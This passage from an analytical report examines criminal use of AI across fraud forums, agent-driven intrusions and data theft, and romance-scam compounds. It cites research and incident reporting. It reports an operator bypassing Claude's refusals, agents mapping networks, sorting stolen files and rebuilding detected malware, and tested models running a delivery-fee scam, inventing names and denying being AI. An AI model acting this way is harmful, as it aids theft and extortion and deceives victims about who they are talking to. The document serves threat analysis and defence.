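Hughes and colleagues compare their findings with two scenarios, which they offer as aids to thinking, not predictions. They name the extreme one the Stand-Alone Complex, after the anime series Ghost in the Shell, in which crime waves seem to arise from networked machines with nobody behind them. In this scenario, sellers package a whole criminal business as a "crime gang in a box", and buyers let agents run it for passive income. People would still have to maintain unreliable tools and respond when police or platforms interfered. The gangs would also compete harder for customers and for resources such as hijacked computers.

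In the mild scenario, Vibercrime, offenders adopt coding assistants piecemeal and the structure of the criminal economy stays the same. The name comes from "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it. Skilled programmers gain a little, and beginners flood the market with fragile products they don't understand. The definition is loose, though, because the team also expects Vibercrime to drastically reduce the staff needed to start and grow a criminal business. That would be a large change to the criminal economy.

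The study found elements of both scenarios. Coding fits Vibercrime, as assistants became standard without changing who succeeds. The contest between bot operators and platforms' detection systems comes closest to the Stand-Alone Complex, with large automated networks earning a small amount from each account. That contest predates chatbots, and people still do much of the work.

### What safeguards cost offenders

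The companies behind the main chatbots close the accounts of people who misuse them and train the chatbots to refuse criminal requests. Forum users find these safeguards a burden. They had early successes in getting round refusals, but became frustrated after late 2024, when methods became hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. By 2026 their attempts had become more elaborate.

A safeguard that a determined person can bypass may still prevent large-scale use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding a workaround takes an offender five hours. A workaround that lasts a year averages about six minutes of work a week, while one that lasts only a week takes five hours every week, and anything built on it keeps breaking. Hughes and colleagues think this friction has kept some uses of AI from growing into stable businesses.

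They also find evidence in prices. In 2023 one seller charged about a dollar for each fake nude image of a real person. Few people would pay for such images if any chatbot would produce them, so the price over time could roughly measure how well safeguards work. In early 2026 the image generator of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, let untrained users make sexualised images of real people, and the abuse spread so widely that critics called for a ban on X.

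Offenders can avoid the companies by running a freely available model on their own computer. Those models are generally weaker and slower, and need expensive hardware. One member of a forum that Dupont and colleagues studied asked how long it would take to train a model for writing malware on a single powerful graphics card. The reply was that it would take months to years and the result would never be perfect.

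Fear of surveillance also discourages use. Experienced members assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic monitor conversations and cooperate with the police. They were equally wary of criminal AI services, which might be police traps or pass stolen data to the seller, so even a tool that refuses nothing can be too risky to use.

Offenders who rely on AI also have to obtain accounts, and bans and usage limits have created a trade in them. As in much of the criminal market, some sellers are scammers. In 2026 Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in scams that offered access to Claude and didn't deliver it.

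This evidence is mainly complaints, which don't show how many people gave up or how many crimes the safeguards prevented. Refusals probably matter least to the skilled programmers who gain the most from AI, because much of what they ask for is ordinary software.

### What security companies describe

Security companies expect much more from agents. Trend Micro (2025) predicted in November that 2026 would be the year cybercrime became fully automated, with agents that "discover, exploit, and monetize weaknesses without human input". Two of its researchers, Hilt and McArdle, argue that an agent could coordinate the services that offenders now buy from several sellers and fit together by hand. They expect the change to come quickly once a leading gang shows that it is profitable, much as ransomware spread after criminals adopted cryptocurrency.

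Hilt and McArdle's evidence comes from systems they built themselves. One sorts the data from a large breach, work that used to take weeks by hand, and drafts extortion emails to the victim company's executives. It shows what professional researchers can make an agent do, but they say that most criminals are still experimenting with rudimentary AI. News coverage lost some of this caution. SecurityBrief UK's *Agentic AI set to turbocharge cybercrime automation* (2025) describes criminals as already starting to use networks of agents, while ITPro's *Trend Micro issues warning over rise of 'vibe crime'* presents the same report as a prediction.

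HUMAN Security (2026), which sells protection against bots and fraud, has more direct evidence about phone farms, which are collections of phones that one operator controls from a computer. Dating apps and social networks find it harder to detect fake accounts that run on real phones, so farms suit scams that need many believable profiles.

In *FunFoneFarm and the Off-the-Shelf Scam Economy*, Elizen, Santos and Sell report that researchers bought a phone-farm kit, took it apart and found every component on open sale. A rack with 20 phone circuit boards costs about $1,000, and an operator who doesn't want hardware can rent virtual phones by the month. The management software comes with manuals and customer support. AI helps the operator write and test the scripts that control the phones, which used to require real programming skill, but Elizen and colleagues say it is "not an autonomous agent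 running the farm".

The researchers make stronger claims about the scams that use phone farms. They found chatbots on sale for dating conversations and argue that one bot can hold hundreds of conversations at once, so that what used to require a team now requires "a subscription and a prompt". But their own budget for a farm with no upfront payment still includes $480 a month for human chatters, which is too little to employ a roomful of staff, and $1,200 for renting phones. They give the total as $2,790 a month, which Muncaster (2026) repeats in *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem*, but the items in their table add up to $2,970.

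The researchers also created dating profiles with deliberately dull descriptions and received dozens of messages within days, most of which they judged to be automated. One conversation about a fake job stalled because the apparent bot couldn't continue until the researcher named a payment service. These tests show that automated accounts are contacting people, but they don't measure how many victims pay.

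### Why both can be partly right

Human Security's account of phone farms agrees with the forums in one respect, as Hughes and colleagues also noticed a marked increase in talk about them from January 2026. But the two accounts use "falling barrier" differently, since Elizen and colleagues measured setup costs while forum members described their earnings. Both can be right, because a lower barrier to entry also brings in competitors.

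The studies also observe different people. Forum researchers mostly see beginners and small operators. Hilt and McArdle expect the change to start with well-funded gangs that hire developers to adapt agents to their business, and such gangs would have little reason to discuss them in public. Human Security sees the goods on sale and the automated traffic that reaches its customers, but can't tell from either how many buyers make a profit.

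Vendors also have an interest in alarming their customers. Dupont and colleagues cite an MIT Sloan School of Management report that called 80% of ransomware AI-enabled, a claim that security professionals quickly debunked. Commercial interest can't explain everything, since ReliaQuest also sells security and largely agrees with the sceptics. In the University of Edinburgh announcement, Collier advised industry, "don't panic yet". He sees a more immediate danger in companies and the public adopting poorly secured AI systems that criminals could attack with little skill.

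A count of offences would help decide between these accounts, but Maras points out that there is no standard worldwide system for recording AI crime and that countries don't share a definition of it.

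## Breaking into systems and sorting what is taken

A stolen password usually gets an intruder into one account or machine, which rarely holds anything worth selling. The intruder knows little about the rest of the organisation's network. The network may include a customer database and a payroll system, but their names and locations make sense only to the people who set them up.

The intruder first has to map the network by listing its machines and accounts and working out which systems trust one another. They then use a password or permission found on one machine to get into another, and repeat this until they reach the systems that matter. Security specialists call this lateral movement. Finally, somebody has to recognise what is valuable among perhaps millions of files and copy it out before the victim notices.

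Breaking into systems and sorting what is taken took skilled people many hours because no two networks are alike. Knowing one company's database software is little help with the next company's, and almost every action returns a page of output that somebody has to read before choosing the next action. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says past operations were limited by the supply of working attack code and of people skilled enough to use it.

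Criminals who broke into a network were already quick to move to a second machine. The security company CrowdStrike, quoted in 7AI's *The Cyber AI Parity Window* (2026), puts the average time from entry to that move at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. The intruders spent much longer afterwards understanding and searching what they could now reach.

### One operator, many victims

In the best-known early case, described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), one hacker used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The Japan Times (2025) lists government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions among the victims, all hit within about a month. The hacker set the goals, and the agent looked for ways in, collected passwords, moved through the networks and helped decide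 which data to take. It also read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that one person with an agent could now do what might have needed a team of sophisticated attackers, OODA Loop reports. Seventeen organisations in a month, or about one every two days, is plausible evidence for his claim but weaker evidence about income. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, but they don't show how much victims paid.

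The breach of nine Mexican government agencies shows the division of labour in more detail, because Gambit Security recovered the operator's logs. According to Gambit's figures in Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1*, the logs contain 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands run by AI over 34 sessions, or nearly five commands per prompt.

The operator used Claude for the break-in and one of OpenAI's models to read the stolen data. The operator ran data from 305 internal servers through a custom program, which produced 2,597 structured reports, and then gave the reports to Claude to use in the next steps of the attack. Claude refused some requests, but Live Science reports that the operator got past its safeguards in 40 minutes.

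None of this required new kinds of attack. Hackread describes the methods as quite basic and says the researchers believe the agencies had not kept their software up to date. A competent team could probably have done the same, but would have needed far more hours to deal with nine agencies.

In another case, AI came closer to replacing skill. In February 2026 Amazon's security team described an attacker who got into more than 600 corporate firewalls in 55 countries in 39 days. According to Frank on Fraud's *Hacker With No Skills Used AI To Break Into 600 Companies*, the attacker couldn't compile code. This is compatible with forum members' complaints that beginners got nothing usable out of AI if success depends on the target. Someone who tries enough organisations will find some that a weak attack can open, while a forum beginner trying to write a saleable program can't switch to an easier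 target.

### What a break-in costs

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) describes a theft in which an attacker, probably after money, harvested thousands of credentials (passwords and access keys) in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then put together a group of agents from a coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents did the scanning and harvesting and fixed technical faults without anyone stepping in. The six hours therefore cover the work after entry, which used to be the slow part.

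Anthropic's September 2026 report gives similar timings for people the company suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group that steals data in bulk and demands payment not to publish it. One breach of a software company took hours from first access to mass theft. In another breach, an intruder went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. After breaking into a software supplier, a third intruder took about 34 hours to collect more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 of the supplier's corporate customers, and agents did nearly all of that work.

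Two thefts of payment cards are more useful for measuring cost because investigators could count the attempts as well as the successes. Gambit reported the first in September 2026, and SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) described the second at the end of November. In both, a person chose the targets and set up open-source agents, which then searched for weaknesses and tested or used them.

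| | Online retailers (Gambit) | Payment companies (SOCRadar) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies attacked | Up to 100 | 26 |
| Companies breached | At least 27 | 3 |
| AI cost per company | About $25 | About $3 |
| Card records stolen | Over 600,000 | 737,793 |

Gambit's $25 is an average of costs that ranged from $3.13 to $79.31 per company. These costs may not include preparing and maintaining the attacker's own servers, according to InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026). SOCRadar's figure of $75.77 for 24 runs, reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors*, covers only the fees for using the models.

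The cost per breach is higher than the cost per company attacked, but still trivial for a criminal. Attacking 100 companies at $25 each produced 27 breaches, or at most about $93 per breach. For the payment companies, 28 runs at just over $3 each produced three breaches, or about $30 per breach.

However, all of the 600,000 cards came from two of the 27 companies, according to PCWPlus' *600 ezer bankkártya adatait lophatták el AI-ügynökök segítségével*. If about two companies in 100 are worth robbing and nobody can tell which beforehand, finding each good one costs up to $1,250 in model fees. If a person needed ten hours per company instead, finding one would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Cheap attempts matter most where the payoff is rare and hard to predict, as with tailored phishing of small victims.

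Some offenders don't even pay the model fees. Anthropic found that ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI access keys from victims' systems and used one to attack other organisations for about three weeks. The key's owner was billed for the usage and came under suspicion for the attacks.

People still took part in all of these operations. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, but it still considered a fully autonomous attack unlikely, according to Fortune (2025). A year later Google reported such an attack. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that watches for security updates to widely used software, infers which flaw each update repairs and exploits it, with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion. Google did not name a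 group or state, and data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

The process Google calls fully automated covers the steps from finding a flaw to getting in, but not choosing what to take or making money from it. The system also left traces that were easy to detect, so its operators had traded stealth for speed.

### Where along an attack AI cuts the cost

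These cases suggest that the savings differ from step to step. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), by Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, turns that idea into a method. It examines which part of an attack is expensive for attackers now and whether AI would make that part cheaper, whereas most earlier tests measured whether a model could solve a security puzzle.

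"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" starts from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat analysts, and condenses them into seven typical attacks. It breaks each attack into the phases of the cyber kill chain and judges how much time, effort and expertise each phase has traditionally required. Under this framework, the number of attacks should change where AI could plausibly make a demanding phase easier. The final step is to test models on the skills those phases need.

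The reasoning works like a household budget. If an attack costs the sum of its phases, then

saving = cost of the phase × share of that cost that AI removes

Suppose searching a network takes 100 hours and writing the first email takes two. Halving the search time would save 50 hours, while automating the email entirely would save only two. A model that writes perfect emails would therefore do well in a test but barely reduce the attacker's workload. The framework adds up the effort across steps, whereas the bottleneck rule used earlier takes the smallest capacity of any step. The framework therefore suits a small crew whose members share all the work better than it suits a gang of specialists.

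Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 11 of the 50 test challenges and did worst at exploiting weaknesses. Those scores are now out of date. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had averaged fewer than two steps on the same network, though with a smaller computing budget.

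The simulated network had no defenders watching it and the test didn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would perform against a well-guarded bank. But offenders don't seem to need the strongest models. The people behind the cyber operations Anthropic described in September 2026 were using its ordinary models, and Anthropic found no use of Fable or Mythos.

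In a separate analysis, Anthropic counted 13,873 actions by people misusing its models and found examples of all 14 tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which cover the whole attack. But a count of actions doesn't show which tactic saved offenders the most hours, which is what Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to know.

Like the kill chain, their framework also treats copying files, deciding which ones matter and using them for extortion or sale as a single final phase. These are separate jobs for a thief, and AI has affected them differently.

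### Sorting as a step of its own

Stolen card records need almost no sorting, because every record has the same few fields and a simple filter can separate the useful ones. In SOCRadar's case, where the agents' contribution was breaking into the systems, 400,250 of the 737,793 cards had not expired, and 184,965 came with their security codes.

A company's file servers might hold contracts, medical letters, old holiday rotas and one spreadsheet of passwords, in no particular order and possibly in a language the intruder can't read. Someone used to have to read through the files to find the spreadsheet, which helps the intruder go further into the network, or the medical letters, which help with extortion.

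Many criminals avoided reading their victims' files. A ransomware gang that locks every file doesn't need to know what they contain, and a thief can sell a database unread at a lower price. Sorting therefore limited how much criminals made from each victim more often than it limited the number of victims.

The Mexican logs allow a rough estimate of how much time AI saved on commands and on reports. If a person needs three minutes to plan a command, type it and read the result, the 5,317 commands would have taken 266 hours by hand. Writing the 1,088 prompts would have taken 54 hours at three minutes each, so AI would have saved about 212 hours. Producing the 2,597 reports by hand would also have taken about 212 hours at just under five minutes each, or 866 hours, about four times as long, at 20 minutes each.

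Reading through a server's settings and writing up what matters seems to take closer to twenty minutes than five. If so, the larger time saving came from the sorting. The estimate excludes the time spent building the 17,550-line program that produced the reports, although the operator needed to build it only once.

A human crew would not have written 2,597 reports, though. It would have looked closely at a dozen promising servers and ignored the rest. Some of those 866 hours were spent on work that nobody would otherwise have done, and its value depends on what was on the servers a human crew would have ignored.

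Besides identifying valuable data, the reports covered running programs, settings and login credentials on the servers of Mexico's tax authority, which means much of the reading served to plan the next move. SOCRadar argues that this kind of internal reconnaissance often slows attackers down and that ChatGPT removed the bottleneck. The same text can help an intruder get further into a system and contain data to sell, so an agent that reads all of it can help with both.

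Gambit saw AI used to choose files in other cases too. In August 2026 it described three unrelated attackers. All three used AI to write scripts and attack tools, run their own technical systems, refine commands during live intrusions and identify valuable business information, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*. One of them, a suspected ransomware operator, used Claude Code while inside six organisations.

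Choosing which files to take before copying them may matter as much as the hours saved. Moving a terabyte out of a company takes time and creates unusual network traffic, while moving the best few gigabytes may pass unnoticed. Selective theft is more reliable because the thief is less likely to be caught halfway. Some thieves still take data in bulk. ShinyHunters affiliates, for example, took more than a terabyte from one technology provider and put it on a public website to press for a ransom.

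According to Anthropic, these affiliates tested stolen credentials automatically, graded them for resale and stored the rest for later use. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, searched them for login secrets that developers had left inside and sorted the verified ones into over 100 types. The same person ran a shop for stolen card records and a searchable service built from several French data breaches, one of which included bank account details.

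Anthropic's cases are better evidence that criminals now use AI to sort stolen data for profit than Trend Micro's demonstration is. Anthropic says that humans still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data across its September 2026 cases. An operator who trusts AI summaries can review quickly, but one who plans to demand half a million dollars over a document would probably want to read it first.

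### Spies and thieves

State-linked groups gain more from sorting stolen data than thieves do, because they want the information itself. The clearest case in Anthropic's September 2026 report is a Russian espionage operation. Its methods match public reports on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. The operation used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, much of it from Ukrainian and European targets. It also spent several days reverse-engineering the software of a drone's vision system to recover the design and the list of suppliers.

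The same operation used agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild any malware they had caught. Anthropic thinks this reverses an old advantage for defenders, because each new detection used to slow the attacker down. In a second espionage case, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations and kept research running while they were away from their desks. SecurityWeek reports that Google has watched another China-linked group experiment with an automated system for breaking into a network and working inside it.

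Criminals tend to pick up techniques that states have shown to work, and Anthropic says the autonomous approach it first saw in the 2025 espionage campaign has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. But these cases are not reliable forecasts for fraud, because a spy agency can pay for months of development and doesn't have to sell what it steals.

### How the cases came to light

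Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell security or AI, and much of it exists because offenders were careless. Each of the two card thieves left a server open to the internet. SOCRadar found stolen databases, tools and session histories on one, and Gambit reconstructed its case from the logs on the other. Attackers leave prompt logs and agent settings behind often enough that Cisco Talos devoted a podcast episode to the subject. Offenders who secure their servers are missing from this sample.

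Logs of this kind also make the agent's share of the work look larger than it was. They record each of the agent's 5,317 commands but almost nothing the operator did away from the keyboard, such as deciding whom to attack or talking to buyers. A claim that AI did 90% of an operation usually means 90% of the logged work.

Investigators can check some of what agents log. Gambit compared the logs with the stolen data and confirmed intrusions on the affected websites, so the evidence for the card theft doesn't depend on an agent's own report of success. An unchecked log would be much weaker evidence, because an agent can record a break-in that never happened.

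Anthropic sees what people ask Claude to do, including people who never expose a server, but it can't follow an offender who switches to another company's model, and it seldom learns whether anyone got paid. It warns that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Readers who treat them as average would overestimate how good criminals are with agents.

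Firms that investigate break-ins for clients depend less on offenders' mistakes for their evidence. Sophos (2026), whose analysts handle thousands of incidents a year, concludes that AI is changing the speed of intrusions more than their fundamentals. Its main example is an operator whose agents produced nearly 80 malware components and improved them automatically, cutting weeks of work to days. The operator later used them in a ransomware attack. Attackers still had to get in, move through the network and copy data out through channels that defenders can observe. In an April 2026 attack in Mexico, Unit 42, the investigation team of Palo Alto Networks, saw a clumsier intruder whose actions showed the trial and error of working with a language model.

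Sophos's data also miss some victims, because they cover clients that paid for protection and attacks that somebody noticed. A small retailer may not notice for months that its checkout page is copying card numbers, so it is more likely to turn up on an offender's exposed server than in Sophos's data.

Failed attacks are the hardest to count. After the makers of PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, repaired two serious flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them. It also counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers had exploited in August, against an average of eight a month in 2025. Both findings can be true, since AI may help a few capable groups find real flaws while many other people publish code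 that doesn't work.

Headlines tend to omit the number of attempts behind a theft. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) reports Gambit's figures, but its title could suggest that the whole theft cost $25. The attacker had paid for scans of up to 100 companies and found the cards at two. The number of cards is also a poor measure of the thief's income, because shops, banks and cardholders can cancel a stolen card before anyone uses it, and the price a thief gets depends on how quickly a buyer can spend with it.

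## Keeping up a conversation with the victim

Unlike card thieves, romance scammers and fraudsters posing as bank employees have to talk to their victims. A romance scammer needs the victim to send money willingly, which can take weeks of messages, and a fake bank employee has to keep the victim on the phone. These conversations limited the scale of the frauds, because every reply took a worker's time and most people who replied never paid. Suppose a romance scammer spends ten minutes a day on each person for six weeks, or seven hours in all. If one person in 20 pays, the scammer works 140 hours for each paying victim.

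Fraudsters kept this cost down by discouraging people who were unlikely to pay, and by finding workers whose time cost almost nothing.

### Why an implausible email can pay

By 2012 most internet users had seen an email about a fortune trapped in Nigeria, and many treated it as a joke, but fraudsters kept sending it. In one online catalogue of such emails, 51% named Nigeria and another 34% named a different West African country. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asked why fraudsters who invent stolen millions and corrupt officials don't also invent a less suspicious location.

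Sending a scam email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence, so the fraudster cares less about how many people reply than about what share of them will eventually pay. People who would check the story by searching the web or asking a relative don't reply to an implausible email, so the fraudster spends no time on them. A more believable email would get more replies and more payments, but the extra conversations that led nowhere would cost more than the extra payments brought in.

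Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, put this into a formula. Say a person who pays brings in a net gain of G, a wasted conversation costs C, and a share d of the people who reply would pay. Answering everybody is profitable only if

d > C / (G + C)

If one person in 100 would pay, the gain has to be at least 99 times the cost of a wasted conversation.

A fraudster who can't afford to answer everybody has to guess who is promising, and has to guess more cautiously as victims get rarer. Many gullible people escape because finding them costs too much. Herley worked through an example in which the gain is 20 times the cost and the fraudster can tell a payer from a non-payer nine times out of ten. If payers fall from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the number the fraudster can profitably find falls by a factor of 45. If they fall from one in 100,000 to one in a million, it falls by a factor of 3,500.

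The paper has no figures for what different emails earned, so this explanation fits the catalogue but is untested. Fraudsters may also name Nigeria because they copy one another's letters.

### When a reply costs almost nothing

If software handles the conversation, C approaches zero, and so does the share of payers that a fraudster needs. The fraudster no longer has a reason to put people off. In an invented example, an implausible email brings 100 replies and 5 payments, and a believable one brings 2,000 replies and 10 payments, with each payment worth $600.

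| Who replies | Cost of a wasted conversation | Profit, implausible email | Profit, believable email |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker | $6 | $2,430 | −$5,940 |
| Software | 1.5 cents | $2,999 | $5,970 |

The software doesn't have to be as persuasive as the worker, because it could lose half of the ten payers and still earn more than the worker's best result.

A few months after ChatGPT came out, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) wrote in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* that they expected one person with a laptop to run hundreds or thousands of scams at once. They also expected subtler scams to fool people who would never believe an email from the king of Nigeria. In an episode of the Complex Systems podcast, *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar similarly says that people who felt safe because they could spot the Nigerian email may not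 be safe from what replaces it.

The formula leaves out competition. Herley noted that the share of people who pay may fall as more fraudsters pursue the same targets, which fits the forum members' reports of wary victims and crowded markets.

The price of 1.5 cents comes from *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), which tests whether commercial models will run a scam when simply asked to. In this scam, which is common on buy-and-sell sites, a seller offers a free item, collects a delivery fee of $35 or $70, and disappears. Ten models each played the seller in 120 conversations, and the same model played the buyer. All 1,200 conversations cost $18.12.

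The buyer paid in advance in 737 conversations (61%), usually by the third turn. Eight models each played the seller in almost all of their conversations. xAI's Grok refused all 120, and Anthropic's Opus mostly agreed that the buyer didn't have to pay until delivery, which protected the buyer but didn't count as a refusal. The seller model identified the exchange as a possible scam in 472 conversations, but took the money anyway in 133 of those. Deliberate safeguards therefore exist at this step, but they depend heavily on which model the fraudster picks.

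The 61% doesn't estimate how many people would pay, because the instructions for each simulated buyer said what would persuade it and mentioned a simulation. Three kinds of buyer, including one who was uneasy about paying in advance, paid in 87 to 92% of the conversations where the seller played along. The fourth wanted proof that the seller was a real, findable person, and paid in 21%. Several models got past that objection by inventing a name or phone number. Squire concludes that willingness now limits these models more than ability, which is convincing for a chat of three or four turns about patio furniture, but a romance scam is a much longer test.

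Free replies also weaken a defence that Herley proposed. Volunteers known as scambaiters pretend to be victims to waste fraudsters' time, and enough false victims could make a scam unprofitable, but not if a machine writes the fraudsters' replies. Defenders have automated too. SC Media reported that a researcher at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 described AI personas that had held more than 1,000 conversations with scammers, lasting seven or eight days on average. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) values such personas for the intelligence they gather on scam operations, which doesn't depend on wasting anybody's time.

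### Scam compounds

Criminal groups in Southeast Asia get the labour they need by luring or trafficking people into guarded compounds and forcing them to write to victims. Squire reports that UN investigators estimate hundreds of thousands of trafficked people have had to do this work.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) give the best account of how the work is organised. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 insiders and five victims of romance-baiting, a scam that combines a false friendship or romance with a fake cryptocurrency investment. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also identified more than 500 suspected scam sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines.

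Several scam companies may share a compound. The companies have personnel departments, training courses and daily quotas. They use threats and invented debts, in one case a bill for "breathing seaside air", to keep workers from leaving.

The scam runs in three stages, which Gressel and colleagues call hook, line and sinker. In the hook stage, workers send messages in bulk and ask those who answer about their job, family and investment experience. They drop anyone who has little money, seldom replies or keeps expressing doubts. This serves the same purpose as the wording of the Nigerian email, but workers do it one conversation at a time. In the line stage, which lasts weeks or months, the worker becomes part of the victim's daily routine. In the sinker stage, which begins once the victim trusts the worker, a senior specialist takes over and the victim invests larger and larger sums on a fake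 platform.

Workers need little skill for the first two stages, the hook and the line. One survivor recalled scripted dialogues that "we just had to copy and paste." In a Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87% worked on these two stages. The remaining 13% handled the sinker, management, laundering and technical systems.

On this basis, the paper's abstract claims that 87% of scam labour consists of conversational tasks that are easy to automate. The team reconstructed that figure, which is the share of staff in one division, from insiders' accounts and staffing data. It doesn't measure how much of those employees' work a model could do, but it shows where most of the workers are, and a criminal group that wanted to cut its workforce would start there.

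### A week with a model

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could do the work of the line stage. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and asked them to text with two partners for seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university staff member with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, models that are now several generations old. Both followed a week-long plan based on scammers' playbooks, and the volunteers didn't know that one partner was a machine.

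Of the 32 people who enrolled, 10 dropped out for reasons such as lack of time. The remaining 22 rated both partners on standard trust questionnaires, and the agent scored higher on each one. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if people trusted both partners equally.

| Questionnaire | p-value |
|---|---|
| Emotional trust | 0.004 |
| Feeling of connection | 0.020 |
| Reliability | 0.076 |
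| Trust in an online setting | 0.085 |
| Overall trust | 0.007 |

By the usual threshold of 0.05, the lead is clear for emotional trust and connection but not for the other two scales.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of volunteers (roughly ten people) and the human partner persuaded 18% (roughly four).

The agent's main advantage was probably its attentiveness. Volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and several described it as a good listener. It was always available, unlike a person who does this as a job and has other things to do. It made mistakes that should have exposed it, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself twice, but volunteers accepted its excuse that it was forgetful. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked the right one. The researchers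 attribute this to hindsight, though some volunteers may have had suspicions they were too polite to raise.

The gap in app installations is weaker evidence than it looks because it is a difference of only about six people, and the partners recommended different apps with different stories. The human suggested a puzzle game, while the agent suggested a productivity app, which it had prepared for earlier in the week by mentioning a friend's project. Some volunteers may have wanted one app more than the other. The researchers also acknowledge that experienced scammers would probably have done better than staff with six hours of training.

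The experiment is also far from an estimate of real losses. A real victim has to answer a stranger, keep answering for weeks, move on to a senior scammer and then send money. The experiment skipped the first step, since the volunteers had agreed to chat every day with partners who introduced themselves as part of the study team, and it replaced the last with installing a free app. Somebody who installs a free app for a pleasant acquaintance may well refuse to invest $20,000 with the same person, so the 46% doesn't measure the share of victims who would lose money. The study does show that an agent could pass for a person for a week and win at least as much trust as a briefly trained person, which is most of what a worker has to do in the line stage.

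Even if agents kept the same lead with real victims, the few senior specialists who handle the sinker could become the bottleneck. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that their bosses would not hand this stage to a machine, because it takes improvisation and careful reading of emotions, and a mistake would waste weeks of preparation.

Safeguards did little to slow the conversation. Three commercial content filters that the researchers tested correctly detected none of 250 simulated romance-baiting dialogues. Meta's filter caught 98% of simulated tax scams, which are full of threats, but a friendly chat looks harmless until somebody mentions money. When instructed to play a human character, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also denied being an AI every time the researchers asked.

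### Replacing workers or equipping them

So far the evidence shows compounds using AI to assist their workers rather than replace them. In 34 interviews from late 2024 into 2025, every insider mentioned daily use of ChatGPT. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, a translation or a more refined tone. Fewer than 35% mentioned experiments with more automation, such as software that helps one worker keep up several chats at once. Gressel and colleagues heard reports of automated first messages, but no reports of an agent running the whole line stage.

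Little had changed by August 2026, when Eric Huber of TD Bank showed the Black Hat conference some of the software that scam compounds use. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) describes a dashboard with daily contact targets and a tool that drafts replies from the victim's profile and the worker's false identity. Translation lets workers write to victims in languages they don't know. Huber stressed that these tools do not automate the scam but "help some poor person do the scamming". Human Security's researchers likewise still set aside money for human chatters in the phone-farm budget.

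Insiders said cost was the main obstacle to replacing workers, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than a model. This is plausible. The cheapest models in Squire's test cost under half a cent per payment, for chats of three or four turns, or about 0.15 cents a turn. At that rate, exchanging 40 turns a day with a romance victim for a month would cost about $2, and perhaps ten times as much once the model has to reread a long history with every reply. A worker may handle 30 victims at a time, so equivalent software would cost about $50 to $500 a month. The lower figure is probably less than the cost of feeding, housing and guarding a captive. The upper figure may not be, but falling model prices favour the software.

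Police raids give scam operators another reason to automate, since an operation without workers needs no compound. Gressel and colleagues consider full automation inevitable for these reasons. But their interviews indicate that the final stage falls outside automation, so agents will more likely do the groundwork while a small group of specialists handles the final stage.

Researchers learn about compounds from people who escape or leave them. A group that had already replaced its workers with AI would leave no survivors to interview, so these studies will tend to find workers using AI tools even after some groups have automated the work.

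Better tools may not help the captives in the compounds, because a captive who can handle twice as many victims, in more languages, earns more for the captor. Schneier and Raghavan asked in 2023 whether things would get better, because criminals would no longer need to abuse people to run scams, or worse, because they could run far more of them. At the moment the compounds seem to be both abusing people and running more scams.

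### Phone calls

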